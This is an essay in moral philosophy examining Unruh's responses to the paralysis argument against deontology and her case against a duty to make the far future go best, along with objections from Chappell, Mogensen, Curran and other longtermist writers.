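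To see how the premises combine, suppose a harm counts for h if the driver allows it and kh if she does it, where k is greater than 1, and a benefit counts the same either way. If going out and staying in are equally likely to lead to a given benefit, the benefits cancel out. If both have the same chance q of leading to a given harm, going out is worse by q(k − 1)h. This may be tiny for one possible harm, but there are so many possible harms that the total outweighs the value of the groceries. The same goes for almost anything else she might do, so she should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd, and conclude that non-consequentialists must change some part of their view.

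Their preferred solution is for people to aim at improving the distant future. Someone who works to prevent a catastrophic pandemic can expect to do long-run good that may outweigh the long-run harm. But this permits only work of that kind, and they accept that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They don't mind how demanding this is, because they never saw much merit in the objection that consequentialism demands too much.

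A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, disputes that this is a way out. It argues that anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes astronomical suffering more likely, and that a strong harm-benefit asymmetry gives us a powerful reason not to take that risk. This is a good objection to work that prolongs the future, but a weaker one to work that aims to prevent such suffering.

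Someone could instead reject the first premise, because staying still is sometimes a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you suffocate her by not moving, you kill her rather than merely allow her to die. Unruh accepts the premise for the sake of argument and doubts that rejecting it would help. If every option involved doing harm, we would presumably have to minimise the harm we do, which would again mean devoting our lives to the future.

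### Two replies that fall short

A natural reply is that the distant deaths are too remote from the driver to be her doing. When a motorist hits a pedestrian, we do not say that the parents who conceived the motorist or the doctor who cured her did the harm. Unruh agrees that the constraint against doing harm needs such a limit. She suggests that the constraint covers only proximate harms, which are either reasonably foreseeable or follow directly from the act.

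However, she thinks the deaths in the paralysis argument are foreseeable in the sense that matters, because the driver can know that somebody will die even if she can't know who or how. Suppose an agent can spill an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. She has a strong reason not to spill it, although she can't predict whom it will hurt, or when.

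Another reply is that we are allowed to impose small risks. Unruh bases this on Fiona Woollard's defence of the DDA, which starts from the idea that our bodies belong to us. They would not be ours if other people could injure them whenever it was useful, or if we had to use them to help whenever anyone needed it. The DDA protects us from both. Unruh adds that our bodies would hardly be ours if we could not use an oven or a car because of the slight danger to others. She concludes that we may impose a risk if it is small enough and if having to avoid such risks would seriously restrict our lives. Someone who enjoys dropping stones from her balcony cannot use this defence, because giving up her hobby would not seriously restrict her life.

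Avoiding all distant harm would restrict our lives enormously. But the risk is not small, since the driver will almost certainly cause deaths eventually. Unruh concludes that even if the permission had some weight against such a risk, we might still have to do much less than we do now.

### Ex ante risk

Unruh's own solution depends on ex ante risk, the chance that a given person suffers harm, judged on the evidence available before the act. In her example, Cora drives to the supermarket, and this unpredictably causes Dave to die prematurely 200 years later. If Cora had stayed home, Eugen would have died prematurely instead.

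Suppose that a million people will be alive then, and that exactly one of them will die early because of Cora's choice, whichever option she takes. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being the victim whether she drives or stays at home, so driving does not raise the risk for Dave, Eugen or anyone else. But the million chances add up to 1, so Cora can be certain that her drive will kill somebody.

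Unruh compares this to replacing a loose rock on a motorway bridge with an identical one. If the new rock falls, the person who put it there will have caused the crash, but the drivers below were in just as much danger before. Putting a rock where there was none would be much harder to justify.

In the thesis, Unruh argues that the reason against doing harm is weaker when nobody's risk rises, and too weak to forbid everyday acts. This is not quite enough, because a weaker reason only brings k closer to 1 in the calculation above. If k is still greater than 1, each of a great many possible harms counts slightly against driving. Her later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), explores the claim that when behaviour raises nobody's ex ante risk, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. This claim avoids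 the problem by making k equal to 1, so driving is no worse than staying at home, however many harms there are.

The solution covers only effects that are as likely to prevent a given harm as to cause it. Cora's car may also emit carbon dioxide, which predictably makes the future more dangerous, but Unruh sets such harms aside.

It also conflicts with the relation-centred view as Unruh words it. Driving does not make Dave more likely to suffer harm, but it does make *Cora* more likely to harm him, because if she had stayed at home she would only have allowed his death. The relation-centred view therefore gives Cora a reason against driving, and the same goes for every other possible victim, so the paralysis returns. Unruh could avoid this by counting each victim's total risk of suffering the harm, whoever does it. Her verdicts on Anna and Clara would stay the same.

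But counting total risk can conflict with common moral judgements. In a case that MacAskill and Mogensen use for another purpose, a dealer can sell weapons to a dictator who will otherwise buy them from a competitor. The sale does not raise the victims' risk, so on the 2023 view the dealer's reason against selling is no stronger than her reason against letting the competitor sell. Most people think she should refuse. Unruh suggests in the thesis that judgements like this reflect our doubt about whether the victims would have suffered anyway. That may be part of the explanation, but many people would condemn the sale even if the competitor were certain to supply the weapons.

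### The ambulance and the vaccines

MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar solution, on which an act is justifiable if nobody expects to be worse off overall and somebody expects to be better off. They rejected it because of a case from Frances Kamm, in which a town can buy an ambulance with a computer that will make it run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of people on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance may improve everyone's chances of survival, but buying it still seems wrong.

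Unruh replies that the constraint is about particular harms, not overall prospects. The ambulance makes each resident more likely to die under its wheels, and better access to treatment does not cancel that out. This is a good reply if she can say what makes two harms the same kind. The ambulance passes her test if all premature deaths count as one kind, but Cora fails it if every difference in cause makes a different kind, because nobody could die in a crash caused by her drive if she stayed at home. Unruh needs a standard between these two, but she gives examples and no general rule.

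Some people will object that Cora should also care about not being a killer. Unruh answers with the example of an officer who can send out vaccines from either of two stores. Both contain some contaminated vials that cause the disease, and there is no time to test them. Using the second store would save a little paperwork. It would almost certainly change who falls ill, but not anyone's risk. It seems fine for the officer to use the second store.

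Unruh does think outcomes matter in deciding who owes compensation. She draws on the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that people confuse how to judge an act beforehand with how to judge it afterwards. If two drivers speed equally dangerously and one causes an accident, only that driver owes the victim anything, but both had the same reason to slow down. Cora cannot set money aside for victims she cannot identify, and trying to do so would have unpredictable effects of its own. Unruh allows that governments may have limited obligations to make the future safer, but this is much less than MacAskill and Mogensen would ask of everyone.

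### Knowing that someone will suffer, but not who

The poisoned well case is a useful test of this solution because the agent also knows there that someone will suffer but not who. If the chemical will kill one of a thousand villagers, spilling it raises each villager's risk of death from zero to one in a thousand, so the constraint applies in full.

In a harder case, the well already contains a poison that will kill one villager, and the agent can only replace it with another that will also kill one, probably someone else. Nobody's risk changes, so on the 2023 view her reason against replacing the poison is no stronger than her reason against leaving it there, and a minor convenience could justify the switch. This verdict is much harder to accept than the same verdict in the vaccine case, perhaps because the officer's vials belong to a programme that protects everyone.

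The verdict can also change when the agent learns more. Suppose someone gives Cora a sealed envelope containing the name of the person who will die if she drives. If she opens it and reads "Dave", she knows that driving will kill him and that staying at home will not, so the constraint applies. But she knew before opening it that it contained somebody's name, and that any name would have the same effect. She could therefore avoid the constraint and go shopping by leaving the envelope sealed.

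A comment on the forum post raises this worry about ex ante views in general. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* likewise lists it as a known problem that these views make information about personal identity morally significant. Unruh can reply that what we should do always depends on our evidence, and that nobody can get such an envelope for events two centuries away. This reply is enough to keep trips to the supermarket permissible, but it helps less when a government is choosing between two equally risky factory sites and could find out with some research whom each would injure. Unless Unruh adds a duty to investigate, perhaps as one of the reasonable precautions she already asks of people who impose risks, the government would have more freedom if it did not investigate.

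## The case against a duty to make the future go best

Even if Unruh's solution to the paralysis problem works, and driving to the supermarket wrongs nobody in the distant future, the driver could have spent the afternoon or the money on making that future better. Some longtermists think we have a duty to do such things when enough is at stake. Unruh argues against such a duty in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, her chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. She returned to the subject in an online talk in April 2026, under nearly the same title.

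Unruh argues against deontic strong longtermism, the claim that, in the most important decisions we face today, we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. This goes further than axiological strong longtermism, which is only about value and holds that, in those decisions, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future. Few people think a healthy person does wrong by keeping both kidneys, even if giving one to a stranger would be the best thing that person could do this year.

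### From the best option to a duty

In the same volume, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that we can get from the claim about value to the claim about duty when the stakes are very high. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. In the most important decisions we face today, any option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future.
2. In these decisions a huge amount of value is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the personal cost is comparatively minor.
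3. Whenever that is so, we ought to choose a near-best option.
4. So in these decisions we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

The third step is the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends it against Unruh in *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, calls it extremely modest. Moderate deontologists already accept that we may break a serious constraint, such as the one against killing, if enough lives depend on it. The principle is weaker than that, because it applies only where no serious constraint would be broken. The kidney case isn't a counterexample, because donating requires an operation, which is a substantial burden to weigh against saving one life. If the same kidney could save a million people, keeping it would be much harder to defend.

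Non-consequentialists usually resist demanding duties by appealing to a prerogative, a permission to give extra weight to one's own interests. The far future is so big that this prerogative would have to be implausibly strong. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Andreas Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future*, we would have to count our own lives a hundred million times as heavily as a future life.

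### A duty to help often enough

Unruh questions whether we have the duty from which the prerogative is supposed to exempt us. She describes the view behind the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle as "constrained utilitarianism", because it holds that we always have a duty to aid others unless something outweighs it. Deontologists can instead say that beneficence is an imperfect duty. We must help others often enough, but we have no general duty to choose the option that is best for them, even when doing so would require little sacrifice.

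Suppose a nurse gives a tenth of her salary to a local hospice, but the same money would do far more good if she gave it to a project that prevents pandemics. On the view Unruh rejects, the nurse could be excused from switching only if it were a burden to her, and it would hardly be one. On Unruh's view, she needs no excuse, because she has helped often enough and a prerogative gives her some freedom to choose how she helps, as well as how much she gives up.

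This argument relies on a distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. A requiring reason makes it wrong to refuse without a good enough excuse. A justifying reason makes an act permissible that would otherwise be foolish or wrong, but doesn't make it wrong to refuse. For example, a stranger's need justifies a kidney donor in risking her health but doesn't oblige her to. If our reasons to improve the far future are only justifying, then increasing the number of future people strengthens the justification without creating a duty. Unruh adds that the strength of these reasons plausibly depends on our commitments, intentions and relationships, "in addition to or instead of" how many interests are at stake.

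So far, Unruh's view is a consistent alternative to the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle more than a refutation of it. That may be enough if the burden of proof lies with whoever asserts a duty. In *Longtermism an impracticable attempt …*, Piotr Wygnanski, a Catholic priest, reads her as starting from that presumption and doubts that it is the best starting point. He thinks most people do not experience generous sacrifice as something an argument has shown to be required. This is a fair remark about motivation, but Unruh could agree with it, since her view leaves room for generosity that nobody can demand.

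### A lasting pollutant and a better future

Unruh notes in the chapter that causing harm is intuitively worse than not producing a benefit. Together with her earlier work, this implies that harming people in the year 2300 should be judged very differently from failing to benefit them.

Suppose a chemical firm can either pay for safe disposal of its waste or bury it in cheap drums that will leak into drinking water in the 2200s and make people ill. If the firm buries the drums, it raises those people's ex ante risk of ill-being and helps to cause the ill-being they suffer. The constraint against doing harm applies, so the firm must pay for safe disposal unless it has a very strong reason not to.

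A foundation might have to choose between supporting literacy teaching today and supporting a project to make an already good future better. MacAskill thinks projects of the second kind deserve much more attention. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 percent, but expects a surviving civilisation to be less than 10 percent as good as it could be. If the figures are exactly 80 and 10 percent, the future's expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the best we could achieve. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, while making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80 percent.

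On Unruh's view, the foundation may support either project, and it may choose literacy even if the other project could improve billions of lives. The firm, however, would have to pay for safe disposal to protect a few hundred people. Many readers will accept this in the abstract.

The view is harder to hold alongside Unruh's earlier conclusion that any duty to leave our descendants a standard of living as good as ours must come from justice or beneficence. If beneficence leaves us so much latitude, a strict duty can only come from justice. But in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, Unruh explains that the non-identity problem also threatens duties of justice to future generations, if we cannot wrong people without harming them. Her account of harm answers this for people who are born ill. It doesn't help with people who are born to merely mediocre lives, because it doesn't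 count them as harmed, and theirs is the case where she needs a duty of justice.

### The costless button

Chappell thinks the chapter's view of beneficence is far too lax, and tests it with a case in which helping requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning in a pond, and your finger is resting on a button that will send a robot lifeguard. Hardly anyone would think it decent to lift your finger without pressing the button and explain that you are personally committed to the cause of music.

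Chappell then adds a second button, which supports the arts, and says that only the button you press first will work. Some people may now think you are allowed to choose the arts. But if the original button would prevent a genocide, choosing the arts is plainly indecent again. He concludes that even if we have prerogatives to favour our own causes, high enough stakes override them.

Unruh could answer the pond case by recognising a separate and stricter duty to rescue people in immediate danger. Most deontologists accept such a duty anyway, and without it "often enough" has the ugly implication that someone who has already done her share may watch a person drown. The genocide case is harder, because the obvious difference between it and the case where we may choose the arts is the number of lives at stake. If numbers can take away our freedom to choose, longtermists will point out that the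 most lives are at stake in the far future. She could still say that rescue saves people from harm, whereas making a good future better does not. That reply would defend the foundation that chose literacy, but not one that refused to prevent a plague in the 2200s.

There is some independent support for the idea that we have latitude even when helping requires no overall sacrifice. *Compensated altruism and moral autonomy* discusses a range of cases, which it calls *compensated altruism*, that bear on career choice and social entrepreneurship. If a job that helps distant strangers also pays well enough to make up for its drawbacks, self-interest no longer explains why you may turn it down, yet it seems that you may. The paper explains this by arguing that autonomy gives us permission to choose between options that differ in their valuable features. However, it still accepts that we constantly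 face requiring reasons to help strangers, which Unruh's position puts in doubt.

This middle position fits the button example fairly well. You may choose between the arts and a life because they are different kinds of value, but with only one button, there is nothing valuable to choose instead. But the position is less useful to Unruh, because requiring reasons could outweigh the permission as the stakes rise.

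Chappell also disputes how Unruh uses David Wiggins, from whom she takes the phrase that beneficence is limited "by its true nature". Wiggins uses the phrase to make the point that we have no reasons of beneficence at all to commit atrocities for the sake of good results. The Stakes-Sensitivity Principle is compatible with this point, since it already sets aside cases with serious constraints. Wiggins also makes a separate point, that beneficence is personal, directed at helping this person or that cause rather than at increasing the total amount of good. Chappell accepts this, but says that someone who cares equally about each individual and weighs their interests fairly will end up choosing the best outcome anyway.

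He seems right about the phrase. But Wiggins also writes that most of our specific duties of beneficence arise from our own history, goals and relationships, often in a "non-mandatory manner", which is close to what Unruh wants. Chappell objects that Wiggins gives no argument for that claim.

### Better, but not required

Unruh anticipates that longtermists could give up the word "duty" and say only that it is better to do more good in the long term than less good in the near term. She finds it unclear what difference the future stakes make if sacrifices for present and future generations both go beyond the call of duty. Saving resources for the future would then seem to be one of many ways to discharge an imperfect duty.

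Chappell finds this puzzling, and his argument is the stronger one here. A philanthropist with a million pounds to give away usually wants to know what is most worth doing, not the least she can acceptably do. The size of the stakes can matter a great deal to that question, even if nobody could blame her for ignoring it. Many people assume that we have more reason to help people alive now than future people. Finding that they are wrong would be a surprising result, whether or not we call helping future people a duty.

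Still, it matters whether the nurse has a duty to switch from the hospice to pandemics. If so, she acts wrongly every month she doesn't switch, and other people may reproach her for it. If switching is only better, they can recommend it to her. Greaves and MacAskill said what we *ought* to do, and Unruh's argument is a real obstacle to anyone who takes that "ought" to mean an obligation.

A commenter on Chappell's post, crediting Mogensen, suggests a way to resist even the weaker claim. Perhaps we can add up everyone's well-being to judge which outcome is best, but not to judge how strong our reasons are. We might then have only fairly weak reason to perform an act with superb consequences. Chappell replies that people would then have duties they ought to hope they fail to carry out, which does sound incoherent.

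### Mogensen and Curran

Mogensen has a different objection to deontic longtermism, based on the non-identity problem. Large efforts to improve the far future will change who is born. The people who then live wonderful lives would otherwise never have existed, and someone who never exists has no level of well-being, so we have not made anybody better off. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts for the sake of argument that such a future may be best, but denies that this obliges us to bring it about. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper uses the example of Hiroko, who can have either a mildly happy child or no child. Few people think the child's happiness would give Hiroko a duty to have the child.

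Chappell explains such judgements differently. In *QB: How Much do Future Generations Matter?* (2024), he compares pregnancy to giving up a kidney. We can value dialysis patients' lives without owing them our organs, and value future lives without owing anyone a pregnancy. If that is why Hiroko is free to choose, a foundation that only has to give money doesn't have the same freedom.

Unruh can't easily use Mogensen's objection, because on her account of benefit anyone with well-being enjoys a benefit, including people who would not otherwise have existed. In a review in the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, Unruh (2019) had already pointed out that the non-identity problem has a positive counterpart, the challenge of explaining why we should benefit people when doing so makes their lives go no better than they would have gone otherwise. Because she accepts that we can benefit future people,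 she needs her limit on beneficence to avoid a duty to do so.

Emma Curran's chapter in the volume argues from contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person separately. Suppose some money could either cure a sick child today or lower the risk of a distant catastrophe by one in a million. The child has a strong complaint if we don't help her. Each future person can complain only about losing a one-in-a-million chance, and on this view we may not add their complaints together. Curran's objection therefore weakens if we can give particular future people a good chance of a large benefit, though Unruh's latitude would remain.

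The reviewer in *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find* searched the volume for insights that could change what longtermist organisations do, and wasn't impressed by either chapter. The reviewer has little sympathy for ethical theories that rule out adding up people's interests, and sets Unruh's chapter aside because beneficence towards future people is a core part of the reviewer's worldview. This response indicates who is likely to be persuaded by her, but it isn't a reason to think she is wrong.

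### Extinction

Human extinction is an awkward case for a view that relies so heavily on the distinction between harm and benefit. A catastrophe that kills everyone would injure many people first, and the constraint against doing harm would apply to anyone who risked causing it. But longtermists care about extinction mainly because of the trillions of people who might never live. Those people would have no welfare, so on Unruh's account they would suffer no harm, and preventing extinction for their sake could at most provide benefits. Unruh also suggests that we have special responsibilities to future people because we bring them into existence, but these responsibilities would not extend to people we never brought into existence.

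A strict duty might still have another source. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that when people make sacrifices for our good, they entrust us with a duty to get as much value as possible from what they gave up, and that past generations' sacrifices therefore give us a duty to prevent extinction. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that we aren't obliged to do something just because it would make a sacrifice more worthwhile, and that the argument assumes that causing someone to exist can benefit them. If Kaczmarek and Beard can answer her, Unruh's argument would not rule out their duty, because it rests on what past generations entrusted to us rather than on general beneficence.

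### Where moderate longtermists agree

Many people who call themselves longtermists can accept nearly everything in the chapter. Wygnanski thinks a moderate form of the view is uncontroversial in principle, and supports this with Unruh's remark that of course we should protect future generations from harms that we ourselves might otherwise cause. Floris (2026) notes that philosophers have discussed longtermism mainly within a consequentialist framework, with an undirected duty to do good, and develops a rights-based approach instead. Unruh's argument against a duty to produce the best future does not rule out either position.

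However, the agreement about harm covers fewer cases than it seems to. It implies strict duties for governments and firms that build weapons, burn coal or engineer viruses, but most of the people whom effective altruists try to persuade have done none of these things on any significant scale. A teacher or programmer considering whether to give money to prevent a pandemic that somebody else might start, or to deflect an asteroid, is deciding whether to help, and on Unruh's view she has wide latitude to help someone else instead.
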